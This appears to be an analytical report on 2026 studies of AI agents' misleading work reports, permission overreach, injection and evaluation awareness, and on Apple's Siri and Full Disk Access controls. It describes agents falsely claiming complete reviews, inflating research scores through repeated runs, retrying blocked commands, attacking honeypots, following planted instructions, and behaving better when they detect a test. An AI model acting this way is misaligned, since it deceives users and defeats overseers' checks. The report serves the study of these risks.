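*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of agents claiming work they had not done. Agents had to review a set of files in each of five jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and then explain what their review had covered. The files were short enough for each model to take in at once, so the jobs were feasible. Eleven models did each job 20 times. A twelfth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

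The researchers' software counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The agents' reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs and more than half of all runs.

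The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the models misled in different ways. Opus 5 admitted in 25 runs that it hadn't read everything and falsely claimed in the other 36 that it had. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in only 8 runs, but in 54 it didn't mention that its review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to check further.

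In a second experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, the researchers either required the agent to delegate work to subagents or prohibited it from doing so. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap at least 83% of the time for every model.

It is fairly easy to tell from the records that an agent didn't read a file, but other overstatements take more work to find. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts about 340 unfaithful claims into types, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its code to the wrong place, so the requested change was still undelivered. The 69.3% is a share of the unfaithful claims, not of all reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents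 overstate their work.

#### Epoch AI's research test

Agents can also overstate their results in long, technical reports, even after doing a great deal of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a new method for training language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours on specialized processors. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

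Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both agents still submitted write-ups implying they had succeeded.

Fable 5 and Sol had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good result by luck more likely. If chance typically moves a score by one point in either direction, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points too high, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol didn't mention them. Both also overstated how new their methods were.

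Epoch AI later tried newer models whose training data probably included the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique, but its write-up did not mention the technique. The study covers one research problem and a handful of models, so it cannot show how often models write misleading research reports in general. But checking each sentence for falsehoods may not be enough, because Owen and Bye note that the claims about novelty "weren't directly untrue" but left out the facts a reader needed.

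*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The paper also criticizes the field's reliance on expert reviewers or a single AI judge for almost all its evidence. According to the paper, no known study had checked such verdicts claim by claim against the judgments of people who had not seen the verdicts.

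The same criticism partly applies to Smyth and colleagues' results. Software determined which files the agents had opened, but a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report disclosed the gap.

#### Newer models

Developers report lower rates of deception for their newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra on tasks chosen to encourage dishonesty. When the models were asked a question that needed a web search but had no working search tool, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the models' highest reasoning setting and left out the standard instructions against deception that OpenAI includes in its products.

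Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that they falsely claimed to have completed work less often than earlier models did. But Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to say something false if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless.

A model's rate of dishonesty can also vary greatly between tests. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 system card, the model gave dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 39 of Smyth and colleagues' 100 runs. An investor therefore can't treat a single percentage from a system card as the rate at which an agent misleads its users.

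### Telling error from concealment

Smyth and colleagues compare each report with the agent's own record to distinguish overstatements from errors. If a shop's website displays "order confirmed" but loses the order, an agent that tells its user the order went through has made an error, because nothing it had received contradicted the claim. If the website had displayed "payment failed", the same report would be an overstatement. The researchers can show that the agent had information contradicting its claim without knowing why it made the claim.

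Showing deliberate concealment requires further evidence that the agent created the false impression to keep someone from finding out the truth. The action itself can be evidence of this. An agent that omits a failed step from a summary may have just written a poor summary, but a fabricated log entry is harder to explain innocently. For this reason, the false command outputs in OpenAI's July incident are stronger evidence of concealment, although the agents mainly seemed to be trying to fool an automatic scorer.

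A model's reasoning text can also provide evidence of intent. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye conclude that both agents recognized that the repetition would inflate their scores, but they are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Reasoning text with no sign of cheating would not rule it out either, because the text can leave out what influenced an answer.

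Researchers can also examine a model's internal numerical activity while it works. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. In separate tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was in fact unsure. These findings make ignorance a less likely explanation for the behavior, but they don't show that either model was planning to deceive its user.

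Training may produce misleading reports without any such plan. If graders see only the final report, they may give a lower score to an agent that admits it skipped 12 files than to one that claims to have read them all. Training would then strengthen the habit of claiming success. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed a similar problem in its older o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

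The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* proposes a way to tell a trained habit from a strategy. A habit should persist even when the model no longer has a reason for it, while a strategy should change with the incentives. For example, researchers could tell an agent that admitting a gap in its work will earn full marks. If it still claims to have covered everything, habit becomes the better explanation. If the false claims disappear and then return when only the final answer counts, strategy becomes more plausible.

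Apple's phrase "inaccurate or deceptive outputs" covers all of these cases, and the tests clearly show that such outputs occur. "Conceal actions" is narrower if it implies intent, which most of the measured rates do not establish.

### Exceeding permissions and defying directions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats unrequested action as a problem of authorization, not of ability, because users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone. OpenAI tested how often agents overstep in realistic office software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales applications. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complex permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval.

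| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Sending data where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
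| Weakening security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Astra did better than Sol even without the policy, which suggests that its training had already taught it much of the same caution. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, but the table doesn't give the number of trials. The difference between 4.3% and 4.5% may well be due to chance.

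The destructive actions that make headlines were already rare for Sol. Astra's remaining failures mostly involved buying things, sending messages and sharing data, all things a phone assistant would do for its user every day.

#### When something blocks the agent

Another OpenAI test is fairly close to Apple's warning about "defying directions". Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use a second model to review risky commands. When a command is blocked, the agent is instructed not to try anything substantively similar. OpenAI started each test run just after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. Astra did neither.

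Agents obeyed ordinary warnings, such as an "access denied" error, less often. After such warnings, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off product safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

The models differed most in a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. The test used some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a honeypot, a tempting shortcut that required the agent to attack part of the test system. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the real problem only 1.3% of the time.

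OpenAI designed and ran all of these tests on a product it was about to sell. But it built the tests of refusals and warnings after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have learned the answers from them. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in these tests doesn't prove that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Malicious inputs

Developers report some of their lowest failure rates for prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal tests with an automated attacker, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra.

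The outside testing firm Gray Swan found higher rates by letting the attacker try repeatedly. Its benchmark contains 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker had an estimated 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and 8.5% against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra.

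Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Digital Applied reports that attacks on Fable 5 during coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could adapt its approach and had 200 attempts per scenario. The two companies used different internal tests, so their figures can't show whose agent is safer.

These before-and-after comparisons also involve different models, so they combine the effects of better training, more capable models and, in Astra's case, added safeguards. They don't show how much any single defense contributed.

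A low failure rate per attempt can still leave many victims, because sending more attacks takes very little effort. If an attacker sent the same planted instruction to 1,000 people whose agents each failed 0.21% of the time, about two agents would follow it. Users can't do much to avoid this, since an agent that manages email has to read messages from strangers.

OpenAI also tested whether agents would follow planted instructions that seemed to come from other agents. During a browsing task, an agent could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior, so the 52% rate is weak evidence of how Sol behaves in ordinary browsing.

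### Recognizing consequences on a phone

An agent can ask for approval before a risky step only if something identifies the step as risky. Apple was studying this problem two years before its warning to investors. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple and the University of Washington, examined whether language models could recognize the consequences of actions in phone apps.

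The researchers first held workshops with 12 experts to list possible consequences, in ten general categories and 35 specific ones. The categories cover the user's intent and the effects on the screen, the user and other people. They also cover whether the user can undo the action, what remains after undoing it, and how long the effects last.

Some of the distinctions are subtle. A messaging app may let the sender retract a message only within two minutes, and an online order is easier to cancel before it ships. One category is whether the user can tell that an action worked. If a phone fails to turn off a garden watering system, the owner may not find out until the water bill arrives.

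Next, 15 participants used a virtual iPhone to record actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. They chose from a list of 97 common apps and produced 250 recordings, of which 209 were complete enough to label. Trained annotators rated 23.9% of these as significant in impact, meaning they would want to perform the action themselves. They rated 49.3% as moderate, meaning they would want to confirm the action first, and 26.8% as safe to automate.

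The researchers applied the same ratings to samples from two existing collections of phone tasks. Only 7.8% of the actions in one and 1.9% in the other had at least a moderate impact. An agent could therefore do very well on those collections while getting almost no practice at recognizing when to stop.

Zhang and colleagues then tested five language models, with four ways of prompting them, on 1,439 recordings from all three sources. The models classified some categories reasonably well but could not reliably classify the more complex ones. Giving them the list of categories improved their estimates of the overall impact. The models tended to overestimate impact, which would lead to needless requests for approval but is safer than underestimating it.

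A single accuracy score would be a poor summary of these results. Most of the recordings came from the older collections, so a program that rated every action as minimal would have been right about 85% of the time while missing every risky one. Disagreement between annotators also limited what the test could measure. The first two agreed on the overall impact 95.0% of the time, but on whether the user could undo an action only 55.5%.

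The models in that study are now several generations old, so its scores are out of date. Researchers have since moved from asking models to label consequences to measuring what agents do. OpenAI's confirmation-policy tests address much the same question as the Apple study, whether an agent stops at the right moment, and they show large improvements within 2026. But those tests used office and browser software, so they don't show how well the new Siri would handle the same decisions on an iPhone.

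### Whether artificial tests give realistic rates

Researchers often choose tasks because agents fail at them, which can make the agents look much worse than they would in normal use. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed their scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. OpenAI warns against expecting the rates in its coding-deception test to match those among its customers.

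A model may also detect the test and behave better than usual. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't correct for it.

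In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and tested whether they cheated less when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Telling them reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's cheating depended on the situation, while Fable 5.1's looks more like a fixed habit. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

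Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a more ordinary programming task with no obvious planted trap. peralice found that it took the planted shortcuts much less often than Opus 5.5 but lied and overclaimed about as much. A good score on obvious traps may therefore be a poor guide to how honestly a model reports its everyday work.

The best reply to both objections is evidence from work that nobody set up as a test. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and it found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic reports a similarly low rate for Opus 5. In both models, the behavior was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at an independent goal.

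OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehavior, and OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed.

These low rates support the view that contrived tests exaggerate how often agents break through restrictions. They don't refute the findings on misleading reports, because Anthropic's 0.01% measures attempts to get around safeguards, while the 80.4% in Smyth and colleagues' study measures misleading accounts of incomplete work. The two rates also use different units. If a completion is one model output and a task takes 100 of them, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect about 1% of tasks.

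Some direct evidence of misleading reports also comes from outside the laboratory. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

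## What Apple does to limit agents on its devices

Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, already carries out actions inside apps, so it is an agent in the broad sense. It does not yet work through long jobs alone. Some reports on the filing state that Apple has no agent of its own. 凤凰网, for example, writes that the company has not released one that completes complex tasks by itself.

### What Siri AI can do

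Apple has expanded Siri AI in stages. In July, its test software let Siri AI draw on information in other companies' apps (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*). MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reports that the next update lets Siri AI do more in and across Apple's own apps, and lets developers create actions for it. Apple has also demonstrated its Passwords app changing login details for a user.

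When asked about agents on the 2 November earnings call, John Ternus replied that Siri still had a lot of room to grow, 凤凰网 reports. He also cautioned that users must know what access they grant, and said he wanted agent features to be safe and private. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) interprets this to mean that Apple will not add agentic tools to Siri AI until it is sure that users understand the risks.

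A week later, *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) reported that such a Siri could arrive as early as 2027 and that Ternus was pressing engineers to work faster. The two accounts are compatible, but a company in a hurry may be tempted to treat a click on "Allow" as evidence that the user understood what they were allowing.

### How Siri AI acts in an app, and when it asks first

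Developers make their apps' actions available to Siri through App Intents, a programming framework that Apple introduced in 2022. For each action, the developer declares a name, the information it needs and the code that carries it out. A bank's app might declare "send money", which needs a recipient and an amount. When a user asks Siri to pay Dana back for dinner, Siri picks that action and fills in the details, and the bank's code makes the payment. Through App Intents, Siri can take only the actions that the developer has declared.

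The framework also lets developers pause an action to ask the user to confirm it, or require the user to unlock the device first. Since 2025, developers have also been able to let users undo some actions. A careful bank would require the device to be unlocked and show "Send $400 to Dana?" before paying. But the developer has to write the confirmation into the action, so two apps can treat equally risky requests differently.

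In its general design guidelines, Apple recommends warning people before an uncommon destructive action that they can't undo. It advises against warnings for common actions that people can undo, because users stop reading alerts they see often. This advice is sensible for buttons but fits agents less well, because someone who taps "Delete" has chosen what to delete, while an agent may have made that choice for them.

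It is less clear what Siri AI itself enforces. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether the system will respect an app's label marking an action as sensitive, how to stop the model from carrying out irreversible actions by itself, and whether Apple supports a record of what Siri AI has done. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums. Apple's usage terms for Siri AI restrict excessive, automated or abusive use but contain no rule on when the assistant must ask before acting.

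### The change to Full Disk Access

A third-party agent on a Mac usually needs more than the actions that apps declare, because much of its work involves files. Apple's security guide says that a Mac app needs the user's consent to open the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. To reach the whole disk, it needs Full Disk Access, which the user must turn on in the system settings.

Apple created Full Disk Access for backup software, which has to copy everything. The permission exposes files, mail, messages and browsing history. Bonnett (2026) points out in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* that an app with this access can read, delete or send files at any time without the user noticing. The Mac developer Michael Tsai wrote in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that the permission was all or nothing, so his spam filter, which needs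 only mail, could also read messages and browsing history. He added that users could not see what an app had done with its access.

On 2 October Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would in future require "very explicit user action". It gave no date for the change and did not describe the new controls. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, interpreted the announcement as a response to Meta's Muse and similar agents, although Apple named no product.

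The journalist Jason Aten had just reported that Muse read his private messages on a Mac after he declined to connect them. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) found Aten's account confusing. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Muse Full Disk Access at some point. If Johnson is right, a technology journalist gave an agent access to everything on his Mac without realizing it, which is the problem Apple said it wanted to fix.

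Gruber suggests that many people misjudge the risk because they are used to iPhones. Even if an iPhone user agrees to every request from an app like Muse, the app can't read their email or iMessages on the phone, because Apple offers no permission for that. On a Mac, agreeing to everything exposes almost the whole disk. An iPhone user can still give the agent the same emails by signing in to an online mail account from inside its app.

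#### The new steps

The details came on 16 November with a test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes how a user now grants the permission:

1. The user clicks a plus button in the settings and finds the app on the disk.
2. The Mac suggests "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user selects. To give it everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
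3. The user clicks a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Only then can the user turn on Full Disk Access, and the Mac asks for a password before it makes the change.

The folder option is the bigger improvement, because it limits the damage even if the user doesn't read the warnings. But apps can't specify which folders they need or check which ones they were given, so users may have to guess. Tsai would also like a read-only option, which would let an agent search a folder without being able to delete anything in it.

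Permissions that users granted before the update also remain in force. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September won't have to go through the new steps unless they remove that access and grant it again.

Apple made a similar change for apps that operate other apps by clicking and typing as a user would. Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026) explains that users can now choose which apps another app may control. In its announcement, Apple also promised an option to make the controlling app ask every time. A blue indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. A full override still lets an app change or delete all the user's data, browse websites as the user and monitor everything the user does.

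Most Mac owners did not yet have any of this in early December. Apple sent developers the release candidate, normally the last test version, on 7 December, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) predicted the public release for later that month.

Two other protections arrived earlier, in macOS 27. An app that tried to read another developer's app data used to trigger a permission request, but *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that the attempt now fails unless the user changes a setting. Apple also moved the database that records permissions. A post quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* notes that an attacker with Full Disk Access can therefore no longer rewrite the user's privacy settings.

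### Clearing out old files

If a user asks an agent to "clear out my old files", it might take "old" to mean anything the user hasn't opened for a year, including tax records and photos of a late grandparent.

If a user asks Siri AI to delete files in a document app whose developer has declared a delete action, Siri AI passes the app a list of those files. A careful developer has the app show "Delete 1,200 documents?" and then move them to a trash folder. Few people will check 1,200 names, so the user can still approve the wrong list, but they can get the files back. If the developer included neither the confirmation nor the trash folder, the app may permanently delete every file on the list.

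On a Mac running the new software, a third-party agent needs the user's permission to access files. If the user chooses only the Downloads folder, the agent can't access tax records in Documents. It can delete anything in Downloads, though, without the Mac showing a prompt for each file. Any further confirmation prompts have to be added by the agent's developer. The user can restore files that the agent moves to the Trash, but will probably need a backup to recover files that it deletes directly with a command.

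If the user clicks through the warnings and grants Full Disk Access, all 5,000 files are at risk, along with the user's mail and messages. The Mac shows its new screens before the agent starts work, when neither Apple nor the user knows what the agent will delete.

### Which dangers remain

| Danger in the filing | Apple's control | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data or systems without authorization | Folder limits and blocked access to other apps' data | Online accounts the user has connected to the agent |
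| Exceeding permissions | A protected permission database | Undiscovered flaws in the system |
| Acting without instructions | Confirmations in apps, and the option to ask every time | Any action within a standing permission |
| Malicious inputs | Folder limits, which leave less to steal | Misuse of the data the agent can still reach |
| Concealing actions | An indicator when one app controls another | No full list of what the agent did |
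| Changes that are hard to undo | Confirmation and undo, where developers provide them | Sent messages and permanently deleted files |

Apple's controls are much better at keeping an agent away from things the user never gave it access to than at preventing it from misusing access the user properly granted. A user might let an agent into Downloads to sort invoices, and one invoice might contain a prompt injection telling it to upload every bank statement in the folder. The agent has permission to read the statements, so the upload goes ahead unless the model ignores the instruction or something checks what the agent sends.

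Apple's controls also have no effect on what an agent does outside Apple's devices. Muse gave a stranger Matt Robb's address through Facebook Marketplace, using an account and settings that Meta controls, so no Mac permission would have prevented it. Apple was partly describing such cases when it admitted that its oversight of third-party agents may be limited.

More warnings may not help much with misuse either. Peter Steinberger, a developer, complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended on a Mac, and that Apple had responded with new, scary ones. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) expects experienced users to click through the new alerts. He thinks the folder option may lead more people to adopt third-party agents, because cautious users will have a safer way to try one. The total number of accidents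 could then rise even though each user would be exposed to less harm.

#### Microsoft's alternative

Microsoft's controls monitor an agent after it has received access and can stop it, which fits Satya Nadella's comparison of agents to insiders. Likewise, a company interviews an accountant before hiring them, but it also limits the payments they can approve and has someone else check the books.

Apple's permissions, like a monitor, are outside the model, so an agent can't widen them with a persuasive explanation. The main difference is that permissions are set before an agent acts, while a monitor responds to what it does. Suppose an office agent with legitimate access to 50,000 files starts deleting 100 a second. A monitor that suspends it after ten seconds would save 49,000 files, but a folder permission would save none because it allows every deletion.

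Monitoring is weaker against a single harmful act that looks normal. An email with a medical letter attached resembles thousands of legitimate emails, and by the time anyone investigates, the recipient may have read it. Microsoft's approach also suits companies better than households, since companies have security staff who can respond to an alarm at night. A monitor also has to track what an agent does with private data, so Apple would probably have to run the monitor on the user's device to keep its promise that nobody else can see that data.

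### The dispute over access

Apple's limits on other companies' agents also protect its own assistant from competition. Heer notes that Siri can access apps on the Mac unless the user excludes them, whereas a rival has to request access. Viticci adds that Siri AI can reach about as much data as an app with Full Disk Access, without going through the same steps or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. He has some sympathy for critics who find it convenient for Apple to discourage users from giving rivals such access.

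The conflict is sharpest in the European Union, over how far the Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rivals the features its own services use. In a June statement quoted by Gruber (2026), Apple claimed that regulators read the act as requiring "nearly unlimited access" for any AI system. Apple said this would let outside assistants read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing control, and warned that attackers can hijack such systems to steal passwords and photos.

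Apple proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission rejected this and all its other proposals. Apple also says it has no date for launching Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

Regulators object that Apple both writes the rules for assistants and competes under them. Under Apple's plan, Siri AI could have spent up to a year and a half winning users with features its rivals did not fully have. The act already lets Apple take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its systems, as long as it can justify them. On the regulators' view, Apple can require rivals' agents to ask before they buy something, but would have to explain why Siri AI needs fewer checks.

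Apple has a good answer when the risk is who receives the data. An outside agent may copy a user's messages to its developer's servers, while Apple says it can't see the private data Siri uses on a device. Its answer is much weaker for prompt injection and misunderstood requests. An instruction planted in an email could mislead Siri AI as well as Muse, and losing 1,200 documents harms a user equally whichever company's model chose them.

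Heer doubts that protecting Siri is Apple's real motive for restricting Full Disk Access. But he argues that the lack of competition helps explain why Siri was poor for a decade, and worries that companies in Apple's position will use privacy and security arguments to hold back rivals. The new Mac controls are easier to defend against that charge than Apple's position in Europe, because Mac users can still give a rival's agent full access.
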